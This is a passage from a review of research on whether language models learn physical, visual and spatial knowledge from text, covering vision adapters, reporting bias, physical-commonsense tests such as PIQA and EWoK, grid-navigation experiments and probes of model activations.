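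| Test | Chance | GLM-5.2 without the image | GLM-5.2 with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| BLINK, one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |

Without the images, GLM-5.2 still achieved about two-thirds of its above-chance score on MMMU-Pro. The images helped when they contained facts that were missing from the question text. In accounting, for example, they raised accuracy from 37 to 57 per cent. In art, the model did slightly better without them.

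BLINK is a better test of sight because GLM-5.2 could only guess without images. The adapter raised accuracy by 24 points on spatial relations and 20 on relative depth, but only 4 on locating objects. Accuracy fell by 14 points on judging which of two surfaces is darker. When given several images, the system often gave no usable answer, probably because it had been trained only on single images.

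Further training of the adapter alone reduced some of these weaknesses. A thousand examples of matching points between images raised the score on that task from 26 to 56 per cent, and a thousand examples of judging visual similarity raised that score from 58 to 84. Counting improved by only 6 points. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results suggest that a frozen text-trained model can use new visual information after very little adapter training.

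Larger text models also made better use of the same encoder. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues trained adapters in the same way for four text-only Qwen3 models. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose from 32 per cent with 4 billion parameters to 45 per cent with 14 billion, then slipped to 43 per cent with 32 billion. Scores without images hardly changed, so the gains did not come just from better guessing.

These experiments relied on more training than the new data alone suggests. The encoder had already learned from images together with a language model. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues also made the initial adapter by converting the one that had connected the encoder to Kimi, using words that the two language models share. The conversion was rough, but it kept some of what Kimi's adapter had learned. By comparison, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an adapter that Meta trained on about 6 billion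 pairs of images and text.

Lee, O'Neill and colleagues also used GLM-5.2's activations to show that the system recognises objects before the language model processes the image. In a photograph of a dog on grass, a linear probe could separate the dog from the background almost perfectly in the adapter's output, which is the language model's input. A common method of reading activations finds the word "dog" only in the middle layers, but it assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer. When the researchers corrected for the changes that later layers make, the patches showing the dog already read as "dog" by layer 12.

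The encoder and adapter therefore do most of the recognising, and the language model receives something close to a list of what is in the image and where. The language model contributes knowledge about dogs and grass, and the ability to reason about them. This matches the division of labour Han and colleagues describe better than their own benchmark scores do. It also means that a system with a frozen language model can describe photographs well even if the language model never learned from text what a dog looks like.

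### Does seeing improve what a model knows in words?

If text leaves out important facts about the physical world, learning from images should help a model answer even text-only questions. Testing this requires comparing a text-only model with the same model after developers have added vision. Comparing models that also differ in other ways, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, can't isolate the effect of images, as the ratings of sensory words showed.

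In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a situation. One asks whether the elbows are higher or lower than the hips when someone stands with their hands behind their back. Others ask which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. People got 86 per cent right, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 69 per cent. That model may have had an advantage, because it had suggested many of the candidate questions.

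| Text-only model | Score | Version with vision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3 | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0 | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3 | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.9 |

Adding vision raised the score in all four pairs, but only by 2.3 points on average, which Yang and colleagues describe as no clear advantage. The versions with vision also had extra training on answering questions, which could explain a gain of that size. Using a larger text-only model raised the score far more than adding vision did.

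Most models did worst on visual questions, especially those about rotating shapes, reading symbols from another angle or picturing the position of a body. Training on photographs and captions may not help much with these, because captions rarely describe how an object would look if it were turned. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so their low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

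A second task compared word vectors. Each of its 349 sets contained a word, a synonym and an opposite, such as "small", "little" and "big". A model passed a set if its vector for the first word was closer to the synonym's than to the opposite's. This is hard for a system that learns from context, because opposites appear in similar sentences. Guessing would score 50 per cent. BERT had the highest overall score, 72 per cent, and VisualBERT, its counterpart with vision, scored 64. But on visual words, CLIP did best, with 75 per cent against BERT's 70. This weakens the claim that images make no difference, but it doesn't prove that they helped, because CLIP has no matched text-only counterpart.

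Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, reach a more favourable conclusion about vision. They compared two text-only Llama 3.1 models with the Llama 3.2 models that Meta built from them by adding vision, and gave all four the same seven text-only tests. In the smaller pair, the model with vision scored 77.5 per cent and the text-only model 68.0. In the larger pair, the scores were 85.5 and 78.8. The advantage was greatest for questions with concrete words, which name things people can see or touch. The models with vision also grouped concrete words more tightly in their vectors, and their ratings of concreteness were slightly closer to people's.

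One test, PIQA, casts doubt on this apparently strong evidence that vision improves knowledge expressed in words. PIQA asks which of two ways to carry out a physical task would work, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The smaller text-only model scored 35.3 and its counterpart with vision 71.9. Lack of physical knowledge alone wouldn't explain a score so far below 50, so the text-only model probably often failed to answer in the required format. PIQA supplied only about 8 per cent of the questions, but without it the gap in the smaller pair falls from 9.5 points to 7.1.

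A more serious problem is that, according to Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), the company kept the language model's weights fixed while training the part that handles images, to preserve the models' abilities with text. If the weights are the same, a prompt without an image should produce the same answer in both versions, and vision cannot have taught the language model anything. IBM's *Meta Llama 3.2 models now available on watsonx* mentions only slight improvements on text benchmarks.

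Roy and colleagues' measurements suggest that something else differed between the models. They measured how widely each model spreads its attention over the rest of the text when processing a word, and correlated this with the word's concreteness. In the second layer, the correlation was −0.32 for the smaller text-only model and −0.28 for its counterpart. The layers that Meta inserts for images all come later, so two models with identical weights should have given identical values for the same text. Later fine-tuning may have changed the weights, or the experiment may have compared different versions or fed them slightly different inputs. None of these explanations would show that images improved the model's understanding of concrete words.

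A fair test would train two models from scratch on the same text, adding images for one and extra text for the other so that both get the same amount of training. Until someone does this at a large scale, the best estimate is that adding images to a text-trained model improves its scores on text-only questions by a few points at most.

### From words to movement

A robot has to turn "lift the cup" into motor commands for a particular arm, and text contains almost no examples of that. Training on text first may still help a controller learn. In 2022, Machel Reid and colleagues trained controllers for simulated walking robots on recordings of earlier attempts, starting either from random weights or from a model that had already learned to predict text. The controllers that started from the text model learned several times faster and often performed better in the end.

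Zecheng Wang and colleagues later replaced the text with meaningless sequences from a simple random process and got gains at least as large, so the benefit may not come from what language reveals about the physical world. Learning to predict any sequence apparently makes it easier for a network to learn afterwards. An experiment that compares a language model only with random weights therefore can't show that a robot uses knowledge from text.

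Robots that follow spoken or written instructions have more to gain from language. In 2023, Google DeepMind built RT-2 by fine-tuning models that had already learned from web text and images. RT-2 outputs each arm movement as a short string of numbers, in the same way that it outputs words. It could carry out instructions involving objects and symbols that did not appear in its robot data, whereas a version trained from scratch did very badly. Because the starting models had seen images as well as text, this comparison does not show how much the text contributed. A third version, started from a text-only model and trained on the same robot data, would show the contribution of text.

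The robot data was also extensive, consisting of about 130,000 demonstrations that people had collected with 13 robots over 17 months. RT-2's web training did not give it any new movements. It could pick out an object that was not in the demonstrations because it had learned about the object from the web, but it picked the object up using motions from the demonstrations. This fits the weak agreement between language models and people on ratings of action, and it suggests that a text-trained model needs much less new data to learn which object to reach for than to learn the movement itself.

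## Tests of everyday physical knowledge

People seldom write down what everyone can see. They write "bananas" on a shopping list, for example, and mention the colour mainly when the fruit is unripe. This produces reporting bias, a mismatch between how often writers mention something and how often it occurs. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. If writers mentioned only those two colours, a model that relied on the counts would estimate that 81 per cent of bananas are green.

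Reporting bias is a good reason to expect text-only models to lack everyday physical knowledge. Researchers have tested for such gaps with questions about colours, materials, tools and positions. The results are easy to misread because a model can answer correctly by recalling a sentence from its training text, or answer wrongly even though that text contained everything it needed.

### The colours of ordinary objects

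Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 objects appears in each of 11 basic colours. Some objects, such as carrots, have one typical colour. Others, such as apples, have a few, and some, such as cars, can be any colour. In Google Books, a colour word came just before 20 per cent of mentions of the any-colour objects but only 6 per cent of mentions of the single-colour objects, as expected from reporting bias.

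They then tested 14 text-only models, all versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on sentences such as "Most bananas are", with the colour left blank. On single-colour objects, RoBERTa chose the typical colour 43 per cent of the time. Picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in the books gives 44 per cent. The models' answers for these objects correlated more strongly with the colour counts from the books (0.63) than with people's ratings (0.40).

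CLIP, which learned from images and captions, does not complete sentences, so Paik and colleagues compared it with the other models by training a small network to predict people's colour ratings from each model's vectors. For new objects, the predictions from CLIP's vectors had a correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings, compared with 0.55 for RoBERTa's. They concluded that images reduce the effects of reporting bias and that training on text alone is inherently limited. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images, because CLIP also learned from different text.

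Results from larger text-only models soon cast doubt on whether the limit was inherent. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and PaLM on the same objects, with five solved examples in each prompt. The table shows how often each version chose the typical colour of a single-colour object. The sizes of the GPT-3 versions are estimates.

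| Text-only model | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 20% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 32% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 54% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 82% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 53% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 73% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 81% |

Larger PaLM models gave answers that were closer to people's ratings and slightly further from the counts. Liu and colleagues discuss ten errors by the largest PaLM model and consider only one a clear mistake, the answer that picnic baskets are red.

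The large models may still have recalled the answers. The counts cover only colour words that come just before an object's name, so they miss sentences like "bananas turn yellow as they ripen". Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also suggest that large models may have learned what "most" means. Someone who writes "a green banana" is usually describing one banana, whereas the prompt was about most bananas. On either explanation, the text contained the information. People rarely state the obvious, but a large enough model can learn from the few times they do. The test doesn't show that a model could work out the colour of an object that no text describes.

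### What an action implies about an object

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible, such as sitting on a chair or climbing a ladder. According to *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), language models can learn affordances mostly because people write about them. The primer cites *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (Forbes, Holtzman and Choi, 2019), which also tested a connection that people rarely write about.

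People know that boats need fuel and that people drive boats. They can also infer that an unfamiliar object probably needs fuel if someone drives it. Writers leave such inferences out because readers can make them themselves. For example, writers have no reason to say that if a person can walk into a house, the house must be bigger than the person.

Forbes and colleagues had annotators label the properties and affordances (possible actions) of objects in photographs. They trained BERT on the labels for 64 kinds of object and tested it on 16 others, so it could not just remember the labels. BERT received no photographs and had to judge whether an object matched a property or an action, and whether an action matched a property of the object involved.

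Scores are in F1, which is 1 when a model finds every true match and no false ones. The pooled score weights every judgement equally. The averaged score weights each property equally (each action in the second row), so rare ones count as much as common ones. For comparison, one expert did 50 items from each task.

| Match | BERT, pooled | Expert, pooled | BERT, averaged | Expert, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
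| Object and property | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Object and action | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Action and property | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Forbes and colleagues conclude that models learn only associations that people write down explicitly, and that connecting actions with properties would require new designs, not more data. BERT scored low on that connection, but the expert's pooled score was almost as low, probably because you can tell little about an object from knowing only that people pick it up. The large gap between BERT and the expert appears only in the averaged scores, and with 50 items spread over up to 50 properties, the expert's score for a given property may depend on a single answer. The experiment shows that the connection is hard to make, but gives only weak evidence that BERT was much worse at it than a person.

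### Choosing a method that works

PIQA, the two-choice test of physical tasks mentioned earlier, includes an item similar to this one. Someone has lost an earring on the carpet and can cover the end of a vacuum cleaner with either a solid seal or a hair net. Only the net lets air through while catching the earring.

For *PIQA*, Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) showed crowdworkers pages from Instructables, a how-to website, to get them thinking about unusual uses of ordinary objects. The workers wrote a goal, a correct solution and a similar but wrong one, often differing by only one or two words. To stop models from using clues in the writing style, the researchers trained BERT on 5,000 of the items, then removed other items whose answers simple classifiers could predict from BERT's vectors.

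Three text-only models were then trained on about 16,000 items. RoBERTa got 77 per cent of the test right, the first GPT model 69 and BERT 67. People got 95 per cent, but that figure is for the majority vote of annotators who had done well on a qualifying test, so a single person would probably score lower.

When the two solutions differed by only one word, RoBERTa's accuracy depended on the word. It was right 90 per cent of the time for "spoon", 75 per cent for "water" and 66 per cent for "freeze". Water has many more uses than a spoon and can be misused in more ways. On pairs that differed by "before", "after", "top" or "bottom", RoBERTa did little better than chance. One item involves removing a strawberry's stem by pushing a straw through the fruit. The straw has to go in from the bottom, but RoBERTa chose the top.

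The filtering guards against clues in the wording, but a model could still recall an answer from its training data. Instructables and many other pages of household tips are on the web, so that data may include the example with the vacuum cleaner and the hair net. Bisk and colleagues thought that models trained on large collections of web pages might eventually beat people on PIQA. They said that matching people by training heavily on similar material would miss the point, because they believe physical knowledge should come from interacting with the world.

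PIQA remains in use. *Global PIQA* (2025), which extends the test to other languages, notes that Google reported PIQA scores for Gemma 3 and Meta for Llama 3. A high score on the original test is now weaker evidence of physical reasoning than it was in 2019, because models are trained on far more of the web.

### When the context decides the answer

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, designed a test in which remembering a sentence is of little use. Each item has two contexts and two target sentences:

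- C₁: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left.
- C₂: The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right.
- T₁: The piano is right of Ali.
- T₂: The piano is left of Ali.

A model gets full marks if it gives each target a higher probability after the matching context than after the other:

P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

Getting only one of these right earns half a mark, so guessing scores 0.5. The test compares each sentence only with itself in another context, so a model wouldn't benefit if T₂ were far more common than T₁ in its training text. The researchers also restricted access to the items to keep them out of future training data.

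EWoK has 4,374 items in 11 areas of knowledge. Some of the physical items ask whether a dropped object is moving towards the ground or away from it. Others ask whether someone can fold or pour something made of fabric or liquid. BERT did poorly on this kind of link between properties and actions. The items come from 880 templates, each filled with five sets of names and objects. EWoK is broader than PROST, an earlier set of physical questions. According to *POSQA* (2023), PROST has 18,736 questions but only 14 templates, so misinterpreting one template can cause a model to fail over a thousand questions.

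The instruction-tuned version of Falcon-40B scored 0.80 on EWoK, the highest of 20 open-weight language models. People scored 0.95. The models did best on social interactions, averaging 0.86, and worst on spatial relations, averaging 0.62. No model scored above 0.75 on spatial relations, while people scored 0.96.

A lack of visual input is unlikely to explain this result. If the piano is to the left of Ali, then Ali is to the right of the piano, and a short program could apply that rule without any visual input. Models with vision also struggle with basic relations such as "left of" and "under", according to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The models in EWoK probably had enough text to learn these relations but hadn't learned to apply them reliably.

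The language models also seem to have relied partly on word associations. As a baseline, Ivanova and colleagues summed the word2vec vectors of the words in each sentence and matched contexts to targets by similarity. This baseline scored only 0.39 overall, but the language models tended to do better where it did better, while people did not. Replacing the names and objects in the items changed two small models' scores by as much as 0.07, although it should have made no difference.

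Scores also depend on how researchers question the models. Ivanova and colleagues found that most models did worse when asked to rate a scenario's plausibility or choose the matching context than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned. Some models gave the same answer to everything. A low score on direct questions can therefore reflect trouble with the format, as with the below-chance PIQA score that Roy and colleagues recorded for a Llama model.

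People made mistakes too. Many accepted that if a bakery is north of Chao and he turns around, the bakery is then south of him. A small model called phi-1.5 even did better than people on questions about physical dynamics, such as whether an object is rolling or sliding. Its developers had trained it mainly on text written by other language models, so in this area, at least, suitable text was enough for a model to outperform people.

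The largest models in this experiment had 70 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models of 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* still cites it as evidence against language models' understanding of the world.

### Unusual tools and altered physics

Tests can also make recall less useful by asking about things people rarely do. A person who has never fanned a fire with a map can see that a map would work and a rock would not. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022) describes an experiment in which Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones tested whether BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 could distinguish uses that would work from those that would not. All three text-only models struggled. GPT-3 did best but still lacked something the human participants had.

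Glenberg's explanation is that people mentally simulate the action with their senses and bodies, while models have only patterns of word use. But the answer also follows from facts found in text, since maps and fans are both light, flat and wide. The models may have learned these facts without combining them, in which case a better text-only model could pass.

*TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested both text-only and vision-language models on 15 types of affordance, using objects mentioned in ordinary sentences. The text-only models had trouble with uncommon affordances, and the models with vision were not reliably better. Both improved after fine-tuning on a few examples. A few examples can teach only a little about objects, so some of the early failures probably happened because the models weren't using what they had already learned.

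A prompt can also describe a new object without relying on its name. In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023), one prompt describes a home-made object, a bundle of thick cloth on a four-foot stick, and another version replaces the cloth with plastic bags. Only the first would make a decent mop, because cloth soaks up water. As in EWoK, the paired versions test whether a model responds to the change that matters. If it rates both objects as good mops, its answers reflect the general shape of a mop but not the material.

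A stricter test changes the laws of physics, so that remembered facts lead to wrong answers. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses everyday language, without modern physics terms, to describe what happens in three imaginary worlds. In one of them, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. A sled given a steady push on smooth ice in that world would move at a constant speed and stop as soon as the push ended, whereas a real sled would speed up and then keep sliding. A model that says the sled in the imaginary world will keep sliding has wrongly applied real physics.

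The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, so models have to disregard the many criticisms of this theory in their training data. The third, Decay World, has invented rules for four areas of physics.

Such tests are useful because a system can predict familiar cases well without having learned the law behind them. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models trained on planetary orbits that predicted the paths accurately but had not learned a law of force that, like Newton's, applies to new problems.

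The first imaginary world resembles some everyday situations, though. A heavy crate on a rough floor also stops when the pushing stops, so a model could get some answers right by drawing on descriptions of moving furniture in its training text. Passing would also mainly show that a model can reason from an unfamiliar description, not that it has learned how real cups and ladders behave. Reporting bias was supposed to keep that everyday knowledge out of text.

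### Errors that scale removed and errors that remain

Over 350 researchers from more than 65 countries contributed to *Global PIQA*, a recent test with two parts. The first part has 103 everyday questions, which two English speakers wrote using ideas from PIQA, EWoK, PROST, Glenberg's early work on affordances and other tests. Native speakers corrected translations of these into 131 language varieties. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The second part has 100 questions in each of 136 varieties, with two possible answers per question. Native speakers mostly wrote these from scratch, often about local food, customs and objects.

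The commercial models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some of them averaged over 90 per cent on both parts. The best open-weight model in the test, Gemma 4 31B, scored 91 per cent on the translated questions in languages with plenty of text. The questions require knowledge of object properties, affordances, space and time, so the basic errors that RoBERTa made with words such as "before" and "bottom" have probably become much rarer.

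Scale is one reason. Among the open-weight models, accuracy rose steadily with size before starting to level off at 30 to 40 billion parameters. But the leading commercial models also accept images and had time to reason before answering, so their scores do not show what can be achieved from text alone. The improvement on object colours is clearer evidence because it comes from text-only models of increasing size. New questions also only partly prevent recall, since the facts they test may already appear in many books.

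The remaining errors are concentrated in languages with little written text. On the translated questions, Gemma 4 31B averaged 88 per cent in European languages and 61 per cent in sub-Saharan African languages. No model scored above 33 per cent in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language. A model that can answer a question in English but not in Ekpeye has the physical knowledge but does not know Ekpeye well enough to use it.

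Languages also differ in which physical distinctions they mark. The researchers dropped a question about whether sugar melts or dissolves, because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both.

Models fail in a different way in Lingala and Plateau Malagasy. In Lingala, the best score was 92 per cent on the translated questions but only 72 per cent on those that Lingala speakers wrote, even though a guess is twice as likely to be right on the second set. In Plateau Malagasy, the best scores were 95 and 76 per cent. The two sets may differ in difficulty, and each has only about 100 questions per language. Still, the drops suggest that models can read these languages well but lack some of their speakers' everyday knowledge, perhaps because few people have written it down.

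## Tests of spatial relations and navigation

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes tested what Llama-2 had learned about real places, which appear often in its training text. When a user describes an invented room, a model has to work out where the objects are from the prompt alone. A text-trained system would need this ability in any unfamiliar building, even if a camera and a captioning program described everything in view.

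### A route in five steps

Suppose a prompt describes a walk on a square grid. You start at a cup. You move right and find a lamp, up and find a drum, right and find a kettle, then down and find a violin. Finally, you move left. What do you find?

The easiest way to solve this is to call the starting point (0, 0) and keep track of the coordinates.

| Move | Position | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | cup |
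| Right | (1, 0) | lamp |
| Up | (1, 1) | drum |
| Right | (2, 1) | kettle |
| Down | (2, 0) | violin |
| Left | (1, 0) | lamp |

The last move leads back to (1, 0), so the answer is the lamp. The prompt doesn't specify that the violin is next to the lamp, and the only way to find out is to combine the moves.

A typical wrong answer would be the cup, which is next to the lamp on the grid, comes just before it in the prompt, and is where the route began. Yamada, Bao and colleagues found in *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-4's mistakes tended towards objects with each of these features in at least one kind of layout.

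### Squares, rings and hexagons

Yamada and colleagues wrote questions like this one for a 3 by 3 square grid, a ring of 12 points, and small triangular and hexagonal grids. They gave each route eight moves and picked the objects at random, so a model could not work out the answer from which objects usually appear together. They also told the models to answer without explanation. The table compares GPT-4's accuracy with that of 18 people, who answered 180 questions in total. Guessing among the objects on the route would score about 0.13.

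| Layout | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Ring | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Triangle | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Hexagon | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| All four | 0.29 | 0.67 |

The text-only Llama-2-70B generally scored lower than GPT-4 but showed a similar pattern across layouts. The models probably do better on square grids because training text contains many tables, descriptions of city blocks and programming exercises about mazes. People also did best on squares and worst on hexagons, which are less familiar and harder to describe in words. When the researchers rotated the square grid by 45 degrees, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 0.71 to 0.66, so the advantage apparently comes from having two straight axes, whichever way they point.

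GPT-4 did worse than guessing on hexagons because it often named the first object on the route. Going round one hexagon takes six moves, so if the last six moves of an eight-move route go round a hexagon, the route ends at the third object. GPT-4 seems to have recognised that the route formed a loop but assumed that it ended where it started.

The comparison with people is uneven, because people had about two minutes per question and GPT-4 had to answer at once. GPT-3.5 was more accurate when it was shown worked examples, such as one that listed the coordinates after every move, but more than about three examples didn't help further. Longer routes were harder even on the same map. Across 6,100 of GPT-4's answers, each extra move cut the odds of a correct answer by about 29 per cent, while the number of connections in the map made no measurable difference.

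The best evidence that GPT-4 represented the grid in two dimensions comes from its mistakes in another version of the task, in which the prompt listed all nine objects row by row before describing the route. In such a list, the object directly below another comes three places later. GPT-4's wrong answers were unusually often three or six places away from the right one, which is one or two rows in the grid. If it had treated the grid as a plain list, most of its wrong answers would have been one place away.

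The order of the list also mattered. GPT-4 scored 0.57 when every row ran from left to right, but 0.44 when the direction alternated from row to row. Adding coordinates to the alternating version raised the score to 0.53.

Yamada and colleagues also tested the models on a family tree of nine objects, with questions such as which object is the moped's cousin. GPT-4 did better on the tree than on a ring of the same size, but worse than on the square. GPT-3.5 and the Llama-2 models did better on the tree than on the square. A model can answer questions about the tree from the stated parent–child links without any geometry, so the weaker models apparently had more trouble with space than with following links.

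### Turning corners

Directions are harder to follow when they depend on which way the traveller is facing. "Right 2, forward 1" leads from (0, 0) to (2, 1) if "forward" always means up the page. But a traveller who turns right to take the first two steps is then facing right, so the step forward leads to (3, 0).

In *Grid Spatial Understanding*, Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026) tested both readings using text alone. Some questions gave directions and asked for the final coordinates. Others gave the coordinates along a route and asked for the directions. Each test had 100 questions, and the prompt included one example with its full reasoning. The last two rows of the table show models that the researchers trained on 3,000 examples.

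| Model | Follow directions, traveller turns | Write directions, fixed axes | Write directions, traveller turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Flan-T5, trained | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Before training, the models often worked out the new heading correctly and then did not use it. GPT-4o also made errors in the turns themselves. In one answer, it wrote that turning right while facing left on the page would make it face right, when it would face up. That answer fits fixed axes, where "right" always means the right of the page. Such axes are standard in mathematics and common in training text. Models also struggled when they only had to convert compass directions into "left" and "right", without coordinates, so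 arithmetic is not the main difficulty.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got every navigation question right and also solved harder versions with very long routes and turns at odd angles. It did less well on a task that combined following a route, keeping track of its heading, picking out two structures from a list of coloured blocks and saying where one stood relative to the other. On average, its answers overlapped with the correct spatial terms by 62 per cent.

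Gemini accepts images, so its success doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone. The two trained models are better evidence for that. Flan-T5 has fewer than a billion parameters and no visual input, yet it beat GPT-4o on all three tests in the table after further training on a few thousand written examples. Sidhu and Hockenmaier also compared small text-only models with similar models that accept images, and found that neither kind was consistently better.

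### Mazes and written coordinates

Maze tests suggest that success depends heavily on how the text presents the layout. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved mazes accurately only when the prompt gave each maze as an adjacency list, which states which cells connect to which. A model can find a path through such a list by following links, as in the family tree, without representing left and right. The models also did not reuse what they had worked out in earlier questions about the same maze.

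Models also struggle with larger spaces. In *MazeEval* (2025), models navigated mazes with only coordinates as feedback, and their performance dropped substantially as the mazes grew. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) tested models on increasingly large grids of text characters and reported that some misread the board or forgot that pieces fall in Connect 4. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) tested fine, middle and large-scale navigation separately to find where such failures begin.

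The strongest recent models have therefore closed the gap on short routes through simple grids, but not on larger or combined problems. They may do this by writing down the position after each move, as in the table of coordinates above. Sidhu and Hockenmaier found that training Llama on answers alone made it worse at navigation, but that it improved greatly when they added written reasoning steps. They did not compare Gemini's accuracy with and without written working. Current reasoning models normally write out intermediate steps, so asking them to answer Yamada and colleagues' questions immediately would show how much of the layout they can track internally.

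Written coordinates are also easier to use for some layouts than for others. *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (2024) let models that accept images draw a map and look at it before answering. This greatly improved accuracy on circles, hexagons and triangles, whereas reasoning in text may be enough for square grids. Hexagonal grids can also have coordinates, but people seldom write them, so models have few examples to learn from.

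### "Above" and "left of" in the activations

If a model can keep track of a layout internally, its activations should represent "above" and "below" as opposite directions, with "left" at right angles to both. "Above and to the left" should be roughly the sum of "above" and "left". Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in a text-only Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters.

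The researchers gave the model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 household objects and six relations, and trained linear probes to identify the relation from the activations. The probes were right every time at all three layers the researchers highlight. This is weak evidence that the model represents space, because each sentence states the relation outright. A probe only has to detect that the sentence contained the word "above", which would be possible even if the model had learned nothing about which direction that is.

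Tehenan and colleagues compared the probes' directions for opposite spatial relations. At layer 24, "left" and "right" were nearly exact opposites, with a score of 0.96 out of 1, but "above" and "below" scored only 0.45, and "in front" and "behind" 0.11. When the researchers used PCA to reduce the directions to three dimensions, all three pairs scored above 0.97. Adding two directions to represent a diagonal also worked fairly well in the reduced space. For example, the sum of "above" and "right" had a similarity of 0.88 to the vector for the diagonal between them, compared with 0.39 in the full activations.

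As with colour, the orderly structure occupies only a few directions. PCA may exaggerate the order because it tends to bring out contrasts. Repeating the analysis with six unrelated phrases would show how much order PCA produces by itself. The vector for a sentence about the diagonal could also resemble the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right" just because the sentence contains both words.

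To test whether the model uses these directions, Tehenan and colleagues asked it where the object was and added one of the directions to an activation just before it answered. They counted a success if the answer named the direction they had added.

| Direction added | Success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

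They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is spread over several tokens. That doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did worst, or why "to the left of" succeeded every time.

The successes show that the directions affect the output, but the change may have made the model more likely to produce the word "above" without moving anything in an internal scene. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities with a follow-up question. Suppose a lamp is above the cup in the prompt, and the researcher then shifts the cup from below the table to above it. If this changes an internal scene, the model's answers should also put the lamp higher than the table. Making the word "above" more likely would not by itself lead to correct answers to questions like "Which of the three is lowest?"

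### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) seemed to provide much stronger evidence against a coherent internal map. The researchers trained models from scratch on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave the start, the destination and a list of turns, such as north, east and north-west. One model learned from shortest routes, another from nearly shortest routes that allowed for traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks.

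Almost every turn the models ranked first was legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

Legal turns are a weak test of a map, however. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which the columns are 1,000 discs high and play continues until the board is full. Someone who picks a column at random will almost always make a legal move, without knowing anything about the board. Their own test compares what a model allows later in the route:

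- Compression: two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. On a square grid, "up, right" and "right, up" end at the same corner, so whatever can follow one can follow the other.
- Distinction: two routes that lead to different intersections or have different destinations should differ in at least some of the continuations they allow.

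A perfect map would score 1 on both distinction and compression. The random-walk model scored at least 0.99 on distinction but only 0.50 on compression, so it often treated one intersection as two different places. The other two models scored 0.10 or less on compression and also did badly on distinction.

Vafa and colleagues then drew a map from the routes that the random-walk model produced. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added others only when a route required them. The map had impossible streets, including one labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a check, they also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, and this map was much closer to the real one.

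Detours made the shortest-route model much less reliable. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 6 per cent. The random-walk model did much better, with 93 per cent of routes valid when they replaced half the turns and 51 per cent when they replaced three quarters.

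### A good map, badly read

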